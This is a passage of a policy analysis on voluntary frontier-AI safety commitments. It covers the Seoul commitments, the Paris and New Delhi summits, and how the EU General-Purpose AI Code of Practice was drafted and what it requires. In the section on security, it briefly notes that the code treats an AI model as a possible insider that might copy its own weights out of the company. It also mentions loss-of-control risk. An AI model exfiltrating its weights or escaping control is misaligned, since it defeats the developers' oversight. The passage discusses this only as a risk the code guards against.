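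In the sixth commitment, companies also agree to follow the framework they publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their policies and safeguards into operation, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. These ratings rely heavily on what the companies told the institute, so they are weak evidence of good practice. They are better evidence of delay, since a company has little reason to understate its progress.

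### The governments' missing thresholds

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. They would work out when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards, for example by helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. The UK government presented this as the first agreement of its kind. Proposals were due before the Paris summit, the same deadline the companies had.

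The governments do not appear to have produced any shared thresholds. The Paris statement contains none, and a month after the summit METR still saw no consensus on acceptable risk. Politics may partly explain this. The British government that had co-hosted the Seoul summit lost office six weeks later, and France was responsible for the next summit.

The governments' failure to agree on thresholds also weakened the companies' promises. In the second commitment, the companies said their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. An agreed threshold for, say, help with biological weapons would have given the companies something specific to align with, and outsiders could have compared each framework with it. Without one, each company could choose its own threshold and still meet the commitment. The companies have a better record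 than the governments on this part of the Seoul agreements, since twelve of the twenty delivered a framework.

### What the text leaves out

Without a common threshold, the same model could be over one company's threshold and under another's. Suppose a new model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but a rival's free model helps just as much. The new model would reach High under OpenAI's wording, because OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. Under its 2025 framework, Meta assessed how far its AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it could have argued that its model added nothing unique. Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline.

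The frameworks do not cover the same dangers. As of December 2025, METR listed only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons as dangers covered by Meta's framework, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment. Meta added provisions on loss of control in 2026.

The text also does not provide for a verifier. The eighth commitment only requires a company to describe what role outsiders play "if at all" in checking its adherence, so a company can satisfy it by explaining that they play none. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) pointed out that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposed that outside reviewers check. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. Jonas Schuett has argued that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only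 superficially.

Before the Seoul summit, the British government had some warning that developers might not keep voluntary commitments. Four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let outsiders test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The next month, the government accepted a new set of commitments that provided for no inspector to check compliance.

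A company that breaks the promises faces no formal sanction. The UK government has not updated its list of signatories since it added the four newcomers, so companies that have published no framework still appear alongside those that have published one. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before frameworks were due and got the same public credit as the other signatories. The only penalty for breaking the promises is whatever embarrassment journalists and watchdog groups can cause. That probably matters much more to companies that recruit safety researchers or sell to cautious businesses than to companies that do neither.

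The text also sets no date after the Paris deadline by which anyone must check the frameworks or update the commitments. The companies have revised their own frameworks, some of them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. One of these revisions dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, which is all the Seoul preamble requires for a change of approach.

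Defenders of the Seoul approach mostly argue that the science is immature. The signatories cited "the evolving state of the science" in the text itself. Microsoft similarly defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Even critics accept part of the argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the frameworks vague and gave them low scores, but thought this might be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

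The argument is strongest for the missing common threshold. A number fixed in 2024 would have had little science behind it, and companies might have designed their tests around it. The argument is much weaker for the other omissions. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing the ideal threshold, and if the science is changing quickly, that is a reason to set a review date. Stelling and colleagues also found that the gap between the typical company and the best practice among its peers was largest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Other industries have decades of experience with those questions, so developers could fix many of the weaknesses without waiting for better science.

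When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the companies' commitments a historic first. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to follow.

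## The Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 summits: what was proposed and what was signed

The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the obvious occasion to follow up on the Seoul promises. The companies' safety frameworks and the governments' shared thresholds were both due by then, and several outside groups urged France to use the meeting to turn voluntary promises into rules. The summit did not adopt a code of conduct for frontier AI. "A code for the Paris summit" can only mean these outside proposals, or possibly the EU Code of Practice, which experts were drafting for the European Commission that winter. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate text.)

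### What outside groups proposed

The proposal with the most explicit link to the AI Act came from the Future of Life Institute. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) urged France, the first country to host an AI summit after the EU adopted the Act, to help make the Act a global standard. Under this plan, the drafters of the EU code would write the Seoul Commitments into it, France would encourage companies to support the code, and countries outside the EU would pass laws with the same content. A company's Seoul promise would have gained legal weight first in Europe and perhaps later in its home country.

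The plan made sense because the Seoul Commitments reached further than the AI Act but lacked its enforcement. However, it depended on other countries wanting to legislate, and the new American administration that took office three weeks before the Paris summit did not want to.

Bello also asked the French hosts to collect the companies' frameworks well ahead of the summit, open them to public scrutiny and persuade leading companies to accept independent verification. Under the proposal, governments would set red lines for five dangers: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. These requests addressed the main gaps in the Seoul text. The institute published them on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, though it had given the organisers some notice by sending interim recommendations in November.

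*AI risk thresholds*, a proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), took up the shared thresholds that governments had promised at Seoul. Countries would agree that international thresholds were needed and adopt interim ones without waiting for better science. The interim thresholds would combine a limit on the computing power used in training with three warning signs: a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, to replicate itself, or to alter and improve its own code. Experts would later turn these descriptions into measurable benchmarks. CFG argued that authorities in radiology and food safety already rely on expert consensus to set interim limits when experimental data are scarce. This is a good reply to the claim that the science is too immature for common thresholds, although a radiation dose is much easier to measure than a model's ability to replicate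 itself.

The same proposal would have committed every participating country to creating a national AI regulator by the end of 2025. It followed the example of civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency outlines what national regulators should do and leaves the details to each country. A country could also have accepted another's finding that a model was low-risk, which would have saved developers from repeating the procedure in every market. The commitment to create regulators went further towards binding law than anything else proposed for Paris. It was also the least realistic, since countries would have had less than eleven months to set them up.

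The French government had invited experts to comment in September 2024. *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024), a response from an American security think tank, urged governments to agree on when a model needs evaluation before release and on a common definition of training-compute thresholds. It also called for research into ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model without revealing its secrets, because states have less reason to keep an agreement if they cannot check that others are keeping it. Finally, it recommended working on specific actions that others could verify and avoiding "the trap of negotiating a single, consensus statement", but France went on to negotiate one.

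### Why the organisers did not want another code

Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the summit, had ruled out new voluntary promises seven months earlier. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Bouverot praised the first two summits but said that governments eventually had to stop "just doing incremental voluntary commitments" and take concrete action. The organisers would review existing promises. When the interviewer remarked that "voluntary" basically meant no one was checking, Bouverot agreed that without checks people had to take companies on trust. Bouverot preferred technical standards and public reporting of how each company measured up to them.

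This was close to what critics of soft law had been saying for years. But most of the concrete actions Bouverot had in mind concerned other subjects, such as access to computing power, data and training for countries without an AI industry, and the effects of AI on work. Bouverot also told the Washington AI Network that talk of safety tended to focus on risks and so hold people back. The French plan mostly shifted attention to other subjects instead of replacing voluntary promises about severe risks with stricter rules.

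The Paris summit did not even take proper stock of companies' earlier commitments. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, the programme excluded follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, adds that many of the Seoul signatories had complied but none presented its framework at the event. Instead, they used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. France could easily have held a public session in which each company had to explain its framework or why it had none.

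The organisers at one point had more ambitious plans for governance. In December, Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* that a draft closing statement envisaged an international consensus and a new global forum, to which the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of national AI safety institutes would contribute. By the end of January, the draft no longer mentioned the forum and referred instead to a dialogue and a scientific panel that the United Nations was already planning.

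### The leaked draft and the signed statement

The newsletter Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January and published it in *Leaked* the week before the summit. The signed text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) is almost identical. It gives the number of participating countries, which the draft had left blank, and spells out an abbreviation. Both versions contain the same misprint, saying that the signatories want to study the job market "though the creation of network of Observatories". Any objections governments raised in the final twelve days did not change the substance.

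The Paris statement lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability, and innovation without market concentration. Its concrete projects are a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. The statement does not use the word "frontier" and contains no requests of the companies that develop the most capable models. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity".

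The statement's signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, then give the companies' earlier promises half a sentence: "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic texts, to "note" something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it or promising to act on it. They do not say whether companies had delivered their frameworks.

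The Canadian list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed.

### Two refusals for different reasons

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, for opposite reasons. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

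Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign was probably true but incomplete. *Expert Comment*, an analysis by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributed the refusal to alignment with Washington and a preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider not signing if the United States declined. The government renamed that institute the AI Security Institute within days of the refusal, which fits its stated concern with national security. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which offers even less on global governance or national security.

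The American position was clearer because Vice President JD Vance set it out in a speech to the other leaders. He warned that hasty legislation could kill AI and criticised EU rules on online content and data protection. He also argued that calls for safety regulation often come from large companies that would benefit if the rules kept out new competitors. Tasioulas and colleagues took this argument seriously but replied that anyone worried about market power should also be willing to enforce antitrust law. Vance's argument applies more to binding rules than to codes, since a newcomer can decline to sign a code.

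### A missed opportunity or a wider agenda

Critics faulted the draft before the summit began. Bradley told Transformer that it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it a wasted opportunity to build on Bletchley and Seoul. The Future of Life Institute asked countries not to sign. Afterwards Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". His criticism carries some weight because a summit with more follow-up would have put more pressure on Anthropic too.

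The case for the wider agenda is that AI affects many people besides those who work on safety frameworks. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats towards human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" but asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks. According to CSIS, the Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 from 30 countries at Bletchley. The wider participation gave more governments a say but made agreement harder.

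Some developers were also sceptical of the earlier focus. Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, told a Paris audience that the company's response to the Seoul Commitments centred on privacy, security, data and multilingual impact, while others concentrated on "more sci fi, long-term risks", MLex reported. Hooker also questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term. Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

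The two verdicts are easier to reconcile than the argument at the time suggested. There were good reasons to widen the agenda, but they do little to justify the text that governments signed. France could have added jobs and energy without dropping the follow-up to Seoul. The Future of Life Institute had suggested that future summits have two tracks, one on general-purpose AI for the countries and companies able to build it, and another on broader public benefits. The statement also did little for the new subjects, since an observatory collects information but commits nobody to act on it.

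Tasioulas and colleagues also saw a missed opportunity, but a different one, in the leading democracies' failure to agree on any shared approach to regulation. They thought American pressure was nudging the EU away from its own approach, citing the EU's decision to abandon a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Act survived, but the Paris summit did not spread the Act's duties beyond Europe, as the Future of Life Institute had hoped it would.

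### The New Delhi company commitments

By the February 2026 summit in India, discussion had shifted from existential risks to the real-world impact of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Unlike France, India collected new promises from companies. Its minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, and IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, lists them among the summit's official documents.

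There are two commitments. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw introduces two and then counts up to four, but the last two only repeat parts of the second. The companies promised to:

1. Publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI systems, so that governments have better evidence on jobs, skills and economic change.
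2. Strengthen their testing of AI systems across languages, cultures and practical uses, especially in the Global South.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage, so the list may be missing one company. The list does not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company, although Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote at the summit.

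| | Seoul Commitments (2024) | New Delhi commitments (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Economic use of AI; performance across languages and cultures |
| What a company publishes | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Statistics on how people use its systems |
| What it tests for | Dangerous capabilities | Reliability in less-represented languages and local settings |
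| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Next summit (Geneva, June 2027) for the usage statistics |
| Can the promise stop a release? | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold | No |

All seven global companies had already signed at Seoul and published a safety framework, so their New Delhi promises added to their earlier ones. The Indian companies had not signed at Seoul, and nobody asked them for a framework in New Delhi. This may not matter much yet, because Sarvam's largest new model had 105 billion parameters, which probably left it well short of the frontier. But the hosts missed a good opportunity to widen the membership of the Seoul Commitments at a summit in India with Indian developers on stage.

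The two new promises are also easy to keep. Neither would make a company delay a model or give up a customer, and both teach the company something commercially useful. A rival that breaks them gains little, so they largely avoid the free-rider problem that affects promises to halt development. They are therefore more likely to last than those promises, but they restrain companies less.

The language commitment has some bearing on safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), another consultancy's analysis, describes it as ensuring that safety testing extends to multilingual capabilities, even though safety was not a core theme of the summit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language has a safety problem that English-only tests would miss. The commitment mostly concerns how well the systems work, so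 whether companies look for such failures depends on how they read it.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the commitment a "massive step forward" but feared that it could become a box-checking exercise. There are about 7,000 languages, and many with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating English tests would miss much of what matters locally. For example, a translated health test might include few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Bhatia and colleagues wanted local experts to help design the tests, independent evaluators to run some of them, and companies to publish detailed results. The company commitments leave all of this to each developer.

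Outsiders will also have trouble following progress. The Asia Group expected companies to report through existing channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire, but nobody verifies the answers and Meta has never submitted any.

### What the states declared

The states' declaration is softer than the Paris statement. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, covers seven themes, including skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. For most of them, the endorsing countries only "take note" of a voluntary project, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a collection of successful uses for others to copy. The text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or the company promises made there.

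In the passage most relevant to developers, under "secure and trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The Paris signatories had noted particular commitments that companies had made. In New Delhi, governments approved of voluntary measures only in general, without identifying specific promises that companies could be held to.

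These omissions probably helped to bring the United States in. The declaration does not mention human rights, gender equality or the UN's work on AI governance, all of which were in the Paris statement, and it adds a reference to "respecting national sovereignty". China, Russia and Iran also endorsed it. The Asia Group saw the non-binding approach as a strength because it made it easier for very different countries to take part in shaping norms. That fairly describes how India got so many endorsements, but the American government had not become more open to international rules. In a speech at the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

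Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped these would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of this had reached the official outcome. His objection is slightly overstated on child safety, since IndiaAI lists a document on the subject among the summit's outputs, but he was right that neither the declaration nor the company commitments addressed loss of control.

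Binding law came up at one session in New Delhi. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, explained how the EU deals with frontier models through a code of practice attached to the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). Benifei said that many companies already complied with the code's provisions on reducing risks, but that the AI Office would need enough resources to match the power of the companies it supervises.

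## How the EU Code of Practice was drafted from the AI Act and the summit texts

The code that Benifei described in New Delhi originated in an attempt to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act.

### The self-regulation proposal of November 2023

On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks after the G7 published the Hiroshima Code, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on the AI Act. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct, rather than rules in the Act itself, to govern "foundation models", an older term for general-purpose models. The EU institutions were in the last weeks of negotiating the Act, and the European Parliament wanted it to include rules for these models.

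The three governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The scheme in Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) would have worked roughly like this:

1. Every developer writes a model card, a document that describes how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. It might include the number of parameters and the results of bias studies and adversarial tests. This was the only mandatory part.
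2. An AI governance body helps to write guidelines and may check the model cards. Companies can report a developer that breaks the code, and the authority makes suspected violations public.
3. Nobody imposes sanctions at first.
4. If developers repeatedly breach the transparency requirements during an observation period and don't correct the problem, the EU analyses what went wrong and may then set up a system of sanctions.

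The governments suggested that the codes could follow the G7's Hiroshima principles. (Only a month earlier, the Commission had said that those principles had no impact on the AI Act negotiations.)

The three governments argued mainly that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate accordingly if it wanted to play "in the top AI league worldwide", as quoted in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). The governments also wanted small developers to make the same promises as large ones. According to The Local, they feared that customers would lose trust in the security of smaller developers and go elsewhere if the code covered only the major ones at first, as Parliament had proposed.

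ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) carried a statement in which Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry and called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy. The argument about applications was also weak for the severe risks the G7 had just listed. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it is dangerous as soon as the novice can use it, whether or not anyone has built a product on it. The governments partly conceded this by asking developers to test the models themselves for security.

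### Duties in the Act, details in a code

The final Act gave each side part of what it wanted. Parliament got binding duties for the models. The Act divides these duties into two tiers, a structure the three governments had explicitly opposed. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The three governments got codes, but as a way to carry out these duties rather than a substitute for them. Neither Parliament nor the member states had included such codes in their earlier versions of the Act. The codes first appeared in the closed final negotiations, so they most likely came from the joint paper, although there is no public record of those talks to confirm it.

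For most products, the EU leaves technical details to European standards bodies. Laura Caroli explains in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* why that would not have worked for these models. Their developers' duties were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and standards take much longer to develop. AI safety was also a young field in which few developers had the necessary expertise. The code is therefore meant to serve only until a standard exists.

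Article 56 of the EU AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". Recital 116 extends this instruction to later reviews of a code. The AI Office must therefore consider texts such as the Seoul Commitments but need not copy them. The Act does not list which approaches count. The drafters made alignment with international approaches one of their working principles, and gave as examples the standards and metrics of national AI safety institutes and standards bodies.

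### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

According to Caroli, the AI Office at first leaned towards a closed process but opened it after public and political pressure. Its consultation drew 427 submissions, and about 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% from model developers. The OECD, two UN agencies and other countries' AI safety institutes had observer status.

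The participants commented, but 13 independent experts wrote the text. The AI Office chose them as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Unlike European standards bodies, the chairs did not have to work by consensus and could keep a rule that most participants disliked.

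They produced four versions in eight months:

| Version | Date | Rules on systemic risk | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 17 measures | A list of six systemic risks, and many open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 19 commitments | Much more detail, with sample performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 commitments | No performance indicators; separate documents for transparency, copyright and safety |
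| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 10 commitments | A shorter text in three chapters |

The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. The third draft, expected in the week of 17 February, came out about three weeks late. The chairs wanted more time to incorporate feedback and make the text legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*.

### What changed between the drafts

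The most visible change was to the list of risks. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final code has four. Automated AI research became part of loss of control, and discrimination moved to a longer list of examples that companies consult when they look for further risks.

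Protection for whistleblowers also shrank. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a separate commitment on it. The final text covers it within a commitment on company culture, which lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. The code otherwise refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers. Soder and Prović thought the directive would probably not protect employees in the United States, where most frontier developers are.

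The chairs had hoped to attach performance indicators, or measurable signs of compliance, to each measure. The indicators appeared in only one draft. The chairs dropped them in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The final revision continued in this direction. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* found that the drafters had cut detail on what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles.

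Some changes favoured the developers, but *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the copyright chapter became stricter at the end, when firm commitments replaced promises of "best efforts".

It is hard to tell who was behind each change. The chairs counted 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and said the feedback led to "substantial changes", but they did not say which submission led to which edit. They had also signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from describing the details until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval. The changes are consistent with pressure from developers, who had the most to gain from fewer indicators and a shorter list of risks. But any drafter would probably have wanted to shorten the second draft, which was almost twice as long as the first.

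### Complaints from industry and civil society

Developers complained that the drafters were going beyond the Act. Meta, which refused to sign the final code, said some of the code's measures went far beyond the Act's scope. The AI Office had also shown some unease about this. In a note in the second draft, it said that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the drafters' ideas on the subject might belong in separate official guidelines.

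The complaint has some legal basis. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, board committees or chief risk officers, all of which appear in the code. The drafters could point to the Act's recitals, which cover independent testing and "accountability and governance processes", but recitals create no duties of their own. In the final text, the drafters put the relevant articles and recitals above each commitment so that readers could check its basis. They could also reply that no developer has to sign the code.

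Some companies objected to the law more than to the code. Forty-six chief executives asked the EU to pause the obligations for general-purpose models for two years, according to Henry Papadatos in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The obligations still began to apply on 2 August 2025.

Civil society groups feared that companies had too much influence. Developers made up only 4% of the plenary, but they had their own workshops with the chairs. Caroli predicted in 2024 that the real discussions would happen in these workshops, making the other meetings less relevant. Campos (2025), the founder of SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, said in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that there were more than ten such workshops.

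One defence of this arrangement is that Article 56 lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process". Developers also know their models best, and a code that none of them signed would have been of little use. Other groups had some access. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how its expert Catelijne Muller presented the organisation's views on the safety chapter several times. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the group on copyright and transparency, published a list of meetings he held in that role. None of this shows how much weight the chairs gave to each side, and special access was a real advantage for the regulated companies, whatever the justification.

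The shorter list of risks drew the sharpest criticism. In March 2025, civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that the third draft left companies free to ignore discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. The final text partly addresses this objection. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they search for systemic risks, with examples including discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, and must analyse any they identify. But a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, whereas it cannot leave out cyberattacks. Leading members of the Parliament later accepted the final code as a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

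The drafters justified their choice of the four risks partly by reference to "international approaches". This is a good reason to include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which governments had singled out at Bletchley and Seoul. It is a less convincing reason to demote discrimination, because the Hiroshima Code, which is broader than the international texts the drafters followed, lists harmful bias among its risks.

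### The ten commitments on safety and security

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the three chapters as separately authored. The transparency and copyright chapters are for developers of any general-purpose model. The third chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk, and is the part that overlaps with the summit texts. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments:

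1. **Framework.** Write a state-of-the-art safety framework, follow it and reassess it at least once a year.
2. **Risk identification.** Cover the four specified risks, search for others, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
3. **Risk analysis.** Test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release.
4. **Risk acceptance.** Decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and proceed only if the model's risks are.
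5. **Safety measures.** Build safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.
6. **Security measures.** Protect the model's weights from theft.
7. **Model Report.** Explain to the AI Office, by the time of release, why the model's risks are acceptable.
8. **Responsibility.** Assign risk management to particular people and bodies in the company, with enough staff, money and computing power.
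9. **Serious incidents.** Track them and report them to the authorities.
10. **Records and publication.** Keep documentation for ten years, and publish summaries where necessary.

The fourth commitment is the EU's version of the Seoul promise to stop. For each of the four specified risks, a company has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It also has to add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve or the safeguards may fail. If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The duty to withdraw a model goes beyond the Seoul text. The company also has to estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, which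 should give the AI Office some warning.

The company still sets the boundaries between tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He accepts that regulators could not yet set such a figure for every AI risk. He sees a more serious gap in the Act, and therefore in the code, which does not cover models that a company uses only internally for its own research. Loss of control could begin with such a model.

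The rules on outside testing are the most detailed in the chapter. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model before release, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company should give them whatever access the tests need, for example to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside testing if it looks early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call, and fails to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the code was published can serve as this reference without a full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This second exception should seldom cover a new frontier model, because the new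 model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no real risk.

After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside researchers free access for further tests. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

A company's security safeguards must at least be designed to stop insiders and a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code counts AI models among the possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. The minimum does not explicitly include attacks by foreign states. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little.

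Including insiders goes against at least one company's recent practice. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that the standard had also proved harder to meet than expected. A developer can change its own framework in this way, but it cannot change the code.

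### The code beside the Seoul and Hiroshima texts

| | Hiroshima Code (2023) | Seoul Commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | What the EU drafters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Disclose risk management policies | Publish a safety framework | Write one with prescribed contents, review it yearly and give the AI Office the full text | Took over and tightened |
| Thresholds | None | Set by the company; stop if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | Still set by the company, but measurable and with a safety margin | Took over and tightened |
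| Independent evaluation | Combine internal and external tests | Consider outside results "as appropriate"; explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | Required before release, with two exceptions | Tightened |
| Security | Protect weights, including from insiders | Protect unreleased weights | Meet a minimum defined by the attacker's skill and budget | Tightened |
| Incident reports | "Work towards" sharing information | No specific promise | First report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days | Added deadlines and a recipient |
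| Publication | Report on each significant release | Publish the framework and progress on the promises, with exceptions | Publish summaries if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Loosened for the public; added full reports for the AI Office |

Papadatos describes public summaries as a requirement of the code and an improvement on current practice. But the commitment applies only "if and insofar as necessary", and a company could argue that the public doesn't need a summary. The Seoul promise to publish had exceptions for particular information but no such general condition. The code's first draft would have committed signatories to "making available" their frameworks.

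The AI Office receives far more information than anyone did under the summit texts. A Model Report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves. Companies must generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. Whether this makes up for the reports being confidential depends on how well the AI Office uses the information. Watchdog groups found the gaps in the Seoul promises by reading public documents, and they cannot check confidential reports in the same way.

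The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. These deadlines come from neither summit text. Three of them match those in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as AI in medical devices. The drafters apparently borrowed those three and added the five-day deadline for breaches.

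### What companies were already doing

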